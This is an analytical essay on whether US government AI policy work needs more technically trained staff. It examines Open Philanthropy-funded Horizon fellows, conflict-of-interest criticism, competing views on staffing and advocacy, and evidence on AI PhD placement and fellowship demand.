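In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15 fellows. That is about $191,000 each, but the total also covered the programme's running costs and funding for host organisations. Ten of the fellows worked at think tanks and other nonprofits, including two each at Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Only five worked in government, three of them in agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services) and two in the Senate (one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee). The programme also covered biosecurity, and two fellows were at the Center for Health Security, so the number working on AI was probably well below 15.

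Open Philanthropy took the programme in-house at first because Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive the money. After one cycle he was satisfied that policy organisations wanted fellows and that suitable people would apply. Horizon then became a separate organisation, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon would now have to raise money from a wide range of sources. The Chronicle named two other donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

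The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, a foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna also run, gave Horizon $11.8 million. The Amado foundation gave $25,000 in two grants, according to Grantable, a database compiled from tax filings. Grantable lists Horizon's expenses from 2022 to 2024 at about $9.7 million, so the Good Ventures money alone would have paid for Horizon's first three years.

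Horizon's current funders are harder to identify. The largest gifts recorded for 2024 came through the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being named in the public record of the grant. Horizon may have found new supporters, or some of its earlier ones may now be giving through these funds.

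Horizon is also a career adviser and a recruiter, as well as a placement programme. In an early 2026 job advertisement on Mediabistro, it said it had placed over 100 experts through its fellowship, attracted more than 150,000 users to its careers website, and helped over 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting.

### Who could become a fellow

When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship in 2021, it said it would look for applicants who were sufficiently aligned with its longtermist priorities, showed signs of being suited to applied policy work, and had some expertise relevant to emerging technology, "broadly defined". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a major moral priority. Open Philanthropy welcomed both technical and non-technical applicants.

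The third criterion was broad. Open Philanthropy explained that people in Washington define technology expertise more loosely than people in San Francisco, and that someone from the health technology industry could usually present their experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity even if they had never built a machine learning system. For a junior fellow, a few relevant classes or a term paper might be enough. The formal guidelines didn't require a technical degree for any track. A graduate degree in any subject was preferred for the more experienced fellows. For think tank posts, knowledge of Chinese or Russian was listed as an advantage, as was data analysis.

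When selecting people, Open Philanthropy expected to give more weight to personality and communication than to knowledge. It reasoned that training could easily cover things like the committee structure of Congress but could not easily change how someone gets on with people. Its examples were all knowledge of government, so it wasn't ranking technical skill below personality. But the preference does mean that selectors were looking for people who would probably have done well in many policy jobs.

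All this makes the programme a poor test of the value of technical training. A fellow might impress a Senate office because they have a background in machine learning, write clearly or are strongly interested in the subject, or because the office got a full-time worker for free. Fifteen people spread over 12 hosts are far too few to separate these causes. The alignment criterion also makes the counterfactual harder to estimate. People who already shared Open Philanthropy's priorities were more likely than most to look for work in AI policy anyway, so the programme may have changed their careers less than it would have changed a typical engineer's.

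Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for the fellowship was to help people interested in its priority areas gain experience and find out whether policy work suited them. It never presented the fellowship as an experiment on technical training, so it is a problem when others cite the fellowship's success as proof that policy needs technologists.

Horizon's current call, as Binghamton University reposted it, has no longtermist criterion. Horizon asks for expertise in the applicant's area of technology and values attitude, abilities and knowledge above formal credentials. Its newest offerings favour experienced people. Senior fellows typically need at least 12 years of work experience, including extensive leadership experience. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as soon as possible, and Horizon recommends it to applicants who have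 already worked in government or policy.

### Founders Pledge's evaluation

In an evaluation written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge recommended it to donors as one of the best bets in the field. Founders Pledge interviewed "several" current and former fellows and "several" other people in American policy, but doesn't say how many, who they were or how it chose them. Everyone interviewed praised Horizon's ability to secure good placements, and every fellow who had looked for a host had found one. The fellows interviewed all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay.

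According to the evaluation, it was too early to judge with confidence how the fellowship affected careers. That caution is sensible, although the evaluation's next sentence gives a retention rate of 100%. The evaluation doesn't assess whether any fellow improved a policy, and it doesn't compare technical fellows with others.

The interviews have a more basic limitation. People who have just received a salary, training and introductions tend to think well of the organisation that provided them, and someone in the middle of a fellowship is unlikely to tell a potential donor that they would have found a policy job anyway. Applicants who narrowly missed out are best placed to say what would have happened without Horizon, but Founders Pledge doesn't mention speaking to any. If most of these applicants found policy jobs in Washington within a couple of years, Horizon's effect on who enters public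 service would be small.

It also argues that the government lacks expertise, partly by quoting politicians. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that officials were constantly playing catch-up, and Senator Ted Cruz said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Their agreement is stronger evidence of a need because they agree on very little else, but neither said that he had a technical post he couldn't fill.

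### A shared funder

A career adviser, a fellowship, a think tank and a charity evaluator all say much the same thing on this subject, but they are not four independent sources. 80,000 Hours, Horizon and CSET have all drawn heavily on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. At CSET, Zwetsloot ran a team that studied how to get more AI talent into government, among other questions about the AI workforce. So the same funder paid for research on the problem, for advice to people who might solve it, and for their salaries. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,149,000 over two years to Successif, which advises experienced professionals who want to work on catastrophic risks from AI.

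Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation would report a shortage 90 per cent of the time if there were one and 45 per cent of the time if there were not. One report would then double the odds that the shortage is real, taking a reader who began at even odds to about 67 per cent. Three reports from organisations that had investigated separately would multiply the odds by eight (2 × 2 × 2), taking the same reader to about 89 per cent. If the second and third organisations had only repeated the first one's claim, their reports would add nothing, and the reader should stay at about 67 per cent.

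The real case lies somewhere between these extremes, since 80,000 Hours consulted government officials and Zwetsloot had recruited staff himself. The reports can be correlated even if everyone is honest. A funder that believes in a shortage will look for people who want to fix it, and an organisation that found plenty of suitable candidates would have little reason to ask for a grant.

Founders Pledge shares effective altruism's approach to giving, but the main reason not to count it as an independent source is that it got much of its evidence from Horizon's own fellows. Its recommended further reading begins with Horizon's website, its list of fellows and their accomplishments, and its career guide.

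Even demand from hosts is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy. It gave grants to some of the 2022 hosts as part of the fellowship, and it provided almost all of the funding for CSET, which took one of the fellows. A Senate committee's request for a fellow is much better evidence that people outside this network want technologists.

### The objection

Politico's investigation, published in October 2023 as Congress was working on its first serious plans to regulate AI, found that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to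 have a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Politico also described Open Philanthropy's links with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the original fellowship, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

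Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that this was a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might conceivably gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, ostensibly independent of the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Most people who would object to that arrangement would struggle to explain why AI is different.

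The objection to funder-paid advisers is the same argument that funders make about lobbyists. An office takes a fellow because it doesn't understand AI, so it is badly placed to notice if the fellow's view of AI is lopsided. The fellow helps decide which risks go into the briefing, which professor to call and which bill deserves the senator's attention. A fellow who believes that the greatest danger is a future system that humans cannot control will make those choices differently from one who worries about biased hiring software. If a single funder picks many of the fellows and prefers people who share its interests, Congress may get a narrow range of advice even if nobody is corrupt, nobody lies and the funder gives no instructions.

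Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might have time for only one attempt at AI legislation. If so, time spent on long-term risk leaves less for problems such as bias and privacy. In Politico's follow-up article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said the network of funded staff was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

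The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, covered the subject again in the autumn of 2025, focusing mainly on export controls on chips. It found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on these controls. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked if the fellow had helped shape the bill.

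### The replies, and the evidence on each side

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but that is hard to accept without qualification for the first cohort. The 2021 announcement listed alignment with longtermist priorities as a criterion. Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. The denial may be literally true, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that it is small. But a programme that prefers people with that interest will attract few who consider the subject a distraction. By the time Politico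 published, the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page, and the denial may be accurate for later cohorts.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team worked as its consultants. Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle the same account and added that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This is a useful safeguard against donors who want a particular clause in a bill, but it wouldn't exclude those who want Congress to take a category of risk more seriously, which is closer to what the critics accuse Open Philanthropy of doing.

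The reply that host offices direct the work is well supported but incomplete. Horizon says so in its call, and several offices told Politico the same. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said that its fellow was mainly working on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, an existing law. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan, and Rounds's didn't reply. A supervisor can stop a fellow from pursuing a private project, but noticing what a briefing has left out takes some knowledge of AI, which the office lacked and wanted a fellow to provide.

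Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows come from across the ideological spectrum, and the Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That is good evidence that Horizon isn't partisan, but it doesn't settle whether the fellows lean one way on AI, because worry about advanced AI and support for export controls are both common in each party. A better reply is that some fellows have, according to the Examiner, published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose heavy regulation. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views, but nobody seems to have counted how many fall on each side.

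The financial part of the objection is weaker than the part about ideas. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, which came with no shares. Moskovitz said he would put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. It is also unclear whether the policies would enrich anyone. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect the leading companies because few others could comply. Levine replied that rules aimed only at the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and not their smaller competitors. They could both be right about different bills, depending on where each sets its threshold. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of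 Anthropic, had publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Politico shows convincingly who paid for the fellows and that they had access to important discussions. Photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Politico doesn't identify any bill text that a fellow wrote to suit a funder. Its most detailed example of someone promoting a policy involves Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year. Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. He was an established researcher at RAND, and Politico doesn't describe him as a Horizon fellow, so the example supports a complaint about grants to think tanks more than one about fellowships.

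The critics are not entirely independent of one another either. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune* a few days after Politico's article, retold it without adding new evidence. The Examiner reused Stretton's 2023 quotation. All three also say that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill, although each chamber's own rules govern the offices of members and committees. Those rules limit work that touches a sponsor's interests, so the difficulty for Stretton's argument is deciding who counts as the sponsor. Horizon takes no policy positions, so the rules will restrict little if it alone counts. Counting its donors as well might exclude its fellows from most AI legislation, which is the work they came to do.

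Both sides could settle more of this dispute by comparing the bills, hearing questions and witness lists of offices that hosted Horizon fellows with those of similar offices that hosted fellows from AAAS or TechCongress. If Horizon's hosts paid much more attention to catastrophic risk, and had not done so before their fellows arrived, the critics would have strong evidence.

Technical knowledge can be useful in Congress even if the objection is right. Politico reported that both supporters and critics attributed the network's growth largely to an acute lack of staff with technical expertise in Washington. The critics have no interest in helping Open Philanthropy's case, so their agreement is better evidence of the shortage than another statement from one of its grantees. They also want more technologists, but want someone else to pay for them.

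### Scrutiny since 2025

Later attacks have been broader and more partisan. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had listed hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The loudest critics in 2023 had feared that these donors would help large AI companies by steering Congress towards licensing, whereas Sacks accused them of turning the public against AI. These criticisms don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it harder to treat the funding as simply a way to serve the industry's interests.

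The funding gap may also be narrowing. In 2023, Raji complained that groups concerned with present-day harms were too few and too poor to compete. Cummings (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced the first grants from a $500 million, five-year programme on AI. If some of that money pays for congressional fellows, offices will have a wider choice of advisers, but donors will still fund all of them.

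The House does not appear to have tightened its rules on fellows in response to any of this. Some people would prefer Congress to depend less on outside money. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues that Congress should rebuild the in-house technical staff it lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has taken a smaller step. He is recruiting an AI fellow directly for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). This appears to be the only case of a House member directly recruiting someone to work solely on AI. He is looking for expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so even this job may go to someone without a technical background.

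## The case for other experts and more staff

Most critics of funder-paid fellows still want more technologists in government, but some other writers think AI policy has a bigger shortage of something else. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that officials already defer to technologists too much. Anna Lenhart, who worked as a technologist in Congress from 2020 to 2023, argues that Congress has too few professional staff of any kind. Jason Green-Lowe, who has worked as a data scientist and ran a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, argues that people worried about AI pay for too much research and too little political persuasion. All three have technical backgrounds, so they are not simply lawyers and lobbyists protecting their own professions. However, Green-Lowe was raising money for his group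 when he made his argument.

### Deference to technologists

In May 2023 the Senate held two hearings on AI. At one, senators looked to Sam Altman and other technical witnesses for ways to regulate AI. At the other, on the government's own use of AI, most proposals were about getting computer scientists into agencies. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, saw the same assumption behind both, that technologists should find the solutions because AI is complicated.

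His main evidence is the backgrounds of people who held posts on federal AI bodies. Lynne Parker, a robotics expert, had until recently directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. By his count, every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. He classed 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives, and the other four as having nontechnical backgrounds.

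These categories are loose because they mix people's training with their employers. A Silicon Valley executive may have a law degree, and may have gotten a committee seat more through the industry's influence than out of respect for engineers. The bodies also had little direct authority, as Mittelsteadt admits. Their members were mostly eminent outsiders, whereas the career advisers want to fill ordinary staff jobs. A Senate office could have nobody who can read a model evaluation even if a White House committee were full of computer science professors.

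Mittelsteadt's most detailed example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force, which Congress commissioned in 2020. It studied creating a shared national facility to give researchers and students computing power, data and educational tools. Congress required the task force's 12 members to be technical experts in AI or related fields. The Biden administration later added an economist and a nontechnical policy expert as supporting staff.

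Mittelsteadt thinks the central question was economic. People wanted the facility because they feared that the cost of computing power was keeping everyone outside the big technology companies from innovating. Testing this would mean studying who tries to enter the market and what stops them, which is a job for economists. The computer scientists instead designed a product, which is what engineers do best. Their 104-page final report explains in detail how to run the facility and introduce its services, but has only two paragraphs on the underlying problem. According to Mittelsteadt, market research indicates that computing costs are mostly not a major barrier to entry, so the task force had designed a solution to a problem that may not exist.

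The members' training may not explain the gap, though experts plausibly do answer the part of a question they know how to answer. Congress asked for a study of how to create the facility, and economists with the same instructions might also have written mostly about how to run it. Research on barriers to entry is about companies, while the facility would serve university researchers and students, who could be short of computing power even if start-ups were not. Mittelsteadt himself says that the facility may be a good idea and that the task force did not fail.

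He also concedes much of what the advisers say about technical capacity. He cites a survey by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, where 87 per cent of government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Half of agencies reported that earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. He recalls the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and writes that governance structures mostly "do not have enough technical capacity". But these examples are about building and using technology. An agency that can't get its own software to work needs engineers, but that doesn't show that the people drafting AI laws need to be engineers.

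The advisers' best reply is that deference often comes from ignorance. The senators at the Altman hearing relied on technical witnesses partly because they could not judge the testimony themselves. A staff member who understood model training could have told them which of Altman's proposals were practical and which would mainly benefit OpenAI. Hiring technologists as staff might therefore reduce the deference that worries Mittelsteadt, provided they advise on technical questions and leave the economics to others.

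Mittelsteadt would rather teach existing officials about AI. He recommends training federal managers and copying a State Department trial in which diplomats spend several years studying a critical technology. In return, they get credit on their records and possibly a better chance of promotion. A policy fellowship instead teaches technologists about government. His approach has some support from the early hiring at Georgetown's CSET, which often took on policy people and taught them about AI. But a diplomat with a few years of study would probably not have spotted the flaw in the 2022 chip threshold.

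### Too few staff of any kind

Congress began employing professional committee staff under a 1946 law that let each standing committee hire experts in its own subject, whatever their politics. These staff still do most of the in-depth investigation and detailed drafting. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) uses Congressional Research Service figures for the House to argue that there are now far too few of them.

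| Year | House committee staff |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 |
| 1992 | 2,233 |
| 1994 | 1,947 |
| 1995 | 1,258 |
| 2010 | 1,508 |
| 2023 | 1,170 |

The total fell by 48 per cent between 1992 and 2023, mostly in 1995. Republicans had promised in their 1994 manifesto, the Contract with America, to cut committee staff by a third. When they took over the House the next year under Newt Gingrich, the number dropped by 689, or 35 per cent. But House committees had already lost 286 people since 1992, while Democrats were in charge. After a partial recovery, they lost another 338 between 2010 and 2023, and neither party has restored the old numbers.

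Lenhart thinks the shortage leads to shallow investigations that consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing designed for social media. She writes that with fewer experts on hand, Congress also produces narrow bills that lobbyists have heavily influenced or even written.

Her main example of what committee staff can do is the House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in 2019 and 2020. Over 16 months, the subcommittee received 1,287,997 documents from the four companies and others. It took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors, former employees and users. At a hearing in July 2020, detailed questions caught the companies' chief executives off guard.

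One brilliant technologist could not have done this alone. A person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 11 years to read all the documents. A technologist could explain how a search engine ranks results or what a company's data would allow it to do, but most of the work needed lawyers and investigators with enough time. A typical Horizon fellow, who has one twelve-month placement, would have left before the work was finished.

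In Lenhart's other example, committee staff also led the drafting of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022. The bill would have set national rules on how companies handle personal data. Congress never passed it, which shows that good staff can give members a serious bill but can't ensure that it passes.

The timing of both examples complicates her case. House committees had 1,229 staff in 2019 and 1,290 in 2020, little more than half the 1992 peak. In 2022 they had 1,178, the second-lowest figure in the series. So the work Lenhart most admires took place when staffing was near its lowest. She could still be right, because a better-staffed House might have run five such investigations instead of one. But a chair who makes a subject a priority can evidently get substantial work out of a small staff, which suggests that leadership matters as well as headcount.

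The House figures also don't show how many of the lost staff were experts and how many did clerical work. Staff totals can mislead in members' own offices too, where nearly one in five people working on any given day is an intern paid by the House, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Offices now advertise specific roles, such as legal or press intern, that look much like traditional entry-level jobs. If Congress spent a larger budget mostly on interns, it would gain workers but little of the experience that Lenhart wants.

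A career adviser or a foundation could reply that it cannot set the House's budget, but it can advise an engineer to apply for a fellowship, or pay for one, which gives the host office one more person. Lenhart's remedy would last longer but requires Congress to spend more on itself. She notes that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January 2027, has promised that Congress will check the executive branch, but his list of priorities doesn't include rebuilding Congress's staff.

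The writer Max Moran takes a position between Lenhart's and the advisers'. Two months before her article came out, he called for Congress to rebuild its in-house technical staff. From 1974 until Gingrich closed it in 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress independent analysis of new technology, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies now employ a combined one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists. A revived office would give members technical advice that neither companies nor foundations had paid for. It would probably work too slowly to help a congressional office decide on an amendment by the evening, so it could not fully replace technical staff who work directly for members and committees.

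### Advocacy over expertise

Green-Lowe's argument is about how the AI safety movement spends its own money. His Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for laws to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. It needed about $1.6 million a year, but in spring 2025 it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe wrote that eight funders and donors, including Open Philanthropy, had turned it down. He appealed to the public and set out his wider case in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). The centre did not raise enough and closed.

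The series argues that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves, and that the movement has many more people producing ideas than people promoting them. Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on American AI governance to estimate that they had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. A similar count of staff at five large AI safety funders found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with experience of political advocacy. He suspects that funders prefer research because they used to do it themselves.

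He calls the first count approximate and did not publish the list behind it, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. More importantly, he sorted people mainly by job title, not by what they studied. The people he counted as researchers could be lawyers, economists or engineers, and he excluded anyone working on technical alignment. He also left out government employees and organisations that mainly recruit people into the field, so the count probably misses most congressional fellows. It may show that the movement has too few lobbyists, but it can't show that government has enough technologists.

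The theory behind the count is a stronger challenge to the advisers. Green-Lowe ranks each activity by how many steps separate it from a change in the law. Officials who make or enforce rules are at the centre. Advocates who try to persuade them are one step away, people who draft bills are two, and people who comment on somebody else's proposal are three. More theoretical research is further out. The outer jobs are useful only because they help people closer to the centre, so they are worth little when there are few such people to help. He compares this to construction, where a crew of 1,000 should certainly have a full-time surveyor but a crew of two should not.

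Green-Lowe puts arguments about the right computing threshold for a rule three steps out. This contradicts the advisers' best argument, that policies fail on this kind of detail. He thinks a bill's chances depend more on the news and on how hard people push for it than on its exact quality, and that even a rough AI safety law would be much better than none.

Green-Lowe may be right about whether a bill passes, but a law that passes may still not work. The 2022 chip controls had strong support in the White House, but Nvidia still found a way around them, and more lobbying would not have fixed that. His view fits better where no rule exists, which was largely the case for the federal laws he wanted on catastrophic risk.

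His experience in Congress also suggests that much of the missing knowledge is basic. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. One member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read the inner workings of a large language model. The director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These anecdotes support the advisers' claim that offices know too little about AI, but they don't necessarily show that offices need technically trained staff, since the whistleblower gap was a legal point and a well-briefed lobbyist can explain a data centre in ten minutes.

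Green-Lowe still found technical people necessary. He writes that the computer scientists and philosophers most likely to care about AI safety are among the least likely to have the skills for Capitol Hill, so he hired some of them alongside people who had those skills, and had the two groups teach each other. He says all three members of his government relations team had at least ten years' experience on the Hill. A colleague with a computer science degree helped set the thresholds in the centre's model bill. That bill would have created a government office with special powers to recruit technical staff, who would check whether private audits of AI systems were accurate and complete. It would also have let the government pay the analysts who track AI chips closer to a market salary. Green-Lowe evidently thinks the government would need technical experts to enforce the law, even if advocates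 matter more in getting it passed.

The centre's record does not settle whether advocacy deserves more money. The centre held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and persuaded three offices to accept changes to their bills, but Congress passed none of those bills. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive session. He does not name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot judge how much the changes mattered.

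One reader replied to his appeal that funders usually know more than the public and rarely publish their criticisms, so donors should hesitate when all the main funders have declined. Green-Lowe answered that none had given him a specific criticism. A former colleague later wrote that the centre had hired too quickly, which left some people in the wrong roles and gaps in important skills, including technical expertise. The centre may therefore have been short of technical staff, though it was the group that had argued most strongly for political skill.

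Other replies apply to advocacy in general. One is that a clumsy campaign can do more harm than a poor research paper, which mostly wastes its funder's money. The campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Another is that tax law discourages donations to the kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely, because they are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot easily make them. These rules would limit spending on lobbying even if every grant-maker had once worked in Congress, which weakens Green-Lowe's explanation of the imbalance but not his claim that it exists. By one estimate, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety nonprofit of this kind spent $310,000.

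### Contradiction or a different order of needs

Mittelsteadt differs from the advisers mostly in how he ranks needs. He agrees that government lacks technical capacity, and 80,000 Hours' 2019 advice recommended graduate study in law, policy and international relations alongside machine learning. He opposes reserving the leadership of AI policy for technologists, and the advisers have not asked for that. They do conflict over training, because an agency that can pay for only one programme has to choose between teaching officials about AI and teaching engineers about government.

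Lenhart's position is compatible with almost everything the advisers say about the value of technical knowledge, though it may conflict with their account of why fellowships help. If overworked offices mainly need another capable person, fellowships would still be worth having, but their success would not be evidence that AI policy needs technically trained people.

Green-Lowe contradicts the advisers more directly. They say technical details often decide whether a policy succeeds, but he considers improving those details a low priority until more people are pushing for the policies. Research posts and lobbying also compete for the same people and money. 80,000 Hours would suggest research or technical governance to an engineer who dislikes networking, while Green-Lowe would urge the engineer to learn to lobby, and to do research only if they really couldn't or wouldn't lobby.

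## Whether technically trained people are scarce

Green-Lowe and Lenhart put other needs ahead of technical expertise, but hardly anyone in this debate denies that technically trained people are rare in government. That rarity is a shortage only if funded posts stay empty. There seems to be no published count of vacant AI policy posts, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and the most popular piece of it is one of the weakest.

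### Where new AI PhDs go

Founders Pledge supports its case for Horizon with the statistic that "less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government". Reuel and colleagues used an older version of this statistic. The figure almost certainly comes from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends every year to departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information. Departments, rather than graduates, answer the survey, so they have to know where their former students went.

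The latest published value for AI is about twice as high. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 1.96 per cent for 2024, up from a low of 0.7 per cent in 2021. These percentages represent very few people. Subtracting the graduates in industry and academia from the yearly totals in Stanford's chart leaves two people who went into government in 2021, three in 2022, seven in 2023 and nine in 2024, so an increase of seven people nearly tripled the share. The same subtraction gives between two and eight people in every year from 2010 to 2020, and the share was clearly below 1 per cent only in 2021 and 2022.

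With numbers this small, the results depend on which departments reply. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 157 of 314 departments and schools (50 per cent) took part in 2024. In 2025 the number fell to 141, but the response rate rose to 62 per cent, mainly because the association invited only 226. If one large department with two graduates in federal laboratories skipped the survey that year, the national figure would visibly drop.

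The survey also covers a narrow group. The 2024 percentage is a share of about 459 people. Stanford HAI uses a much wider list of relevant subjects and counts about 6,000 American doctorates related to AI software in the same year and about 9,600 related to AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security might need a chip designer from an electrical engineering department, but the Taulbee figures would normally leave that person out. The survey records only a graduate's first job, so it would also leave out someone who joined the bureau after six years at Nvidia.

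Many of the graduates couldn't easily work for the federal government, since most of its civilian jobs are open only to citizens. In its 2025 survey, the Computing Research Association found that 44 of the 1,515 new computing PhDs from American universities with a known type of employer went into government (2.9 per cent). The survey doesn't give a separate figure for AI. At least half of computer science doctorates went to people who were not US residents, and the share could be as high as 72 per cent, because the status of many graduates is unknown. If that holds across computing, and all 44 were residents, roughly 6 to 10 per cent of resident graduates went into government. That is still a small share, but it makes government look a good deal less unpopular than the 2.9 per cent figure does.

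Even a perfect survey of graduates would not measure the demand for them. If agencies had filled nine posts for new AI PhDs in 2024, the Taulbee figure would be the same whether they had advertised ten, which would mean almost no shortage, or 500, which would mean a severe one.

A doctorate is also the wrong measure if 80,000 Hours is right that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough. People with that much training are not scarce. Stanford HAI counts about 121,000 bachelor's degrees related to AI software in 2024, 89 per cent of them awarded to US residents. That is over 500 times the 200 people 80,000 Hours once wanted to see start out in American AI policy.

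### Applicants for each place

Fellowship applications are a better guide to whether such people want the work. TechCongress received over 200 applications for its 2022 fellowships and again for its 2023 fellowships. Khan reports nearly 140 placements over eleven years, or about 13 a year, so a class of average size would have had more than 15 applicants for each place.

Horizon's review of 2025, published in January 2026, reported that applications had more than tripled that year. The number of applicants per place can't be calculated without the number of applications, but places clearly didn't grow as fast. The 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, which Horizon called its largest yet, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online database. A newer programme has attracted even more interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced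 a cohort chosen from 3,700 applicants to develop their own proposals on AI safety policy. Even with 50 places, that would be 74 applicants for each.

Some federal technology programmes have published more detailed figures, but these are only a rough guide to policy jobs because the programmes mostly hire people to build and improve government systems. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit that sent senior technologists to help agencies, attracted 3,109 new applicants. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to the president by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, says that 507 of them, or 16 per cent, had AI or related expertise. The Digital Service hired 23 technologists. Only one counted as an AI hire by the end of March 2024, and it planned seven more AI hires by August.

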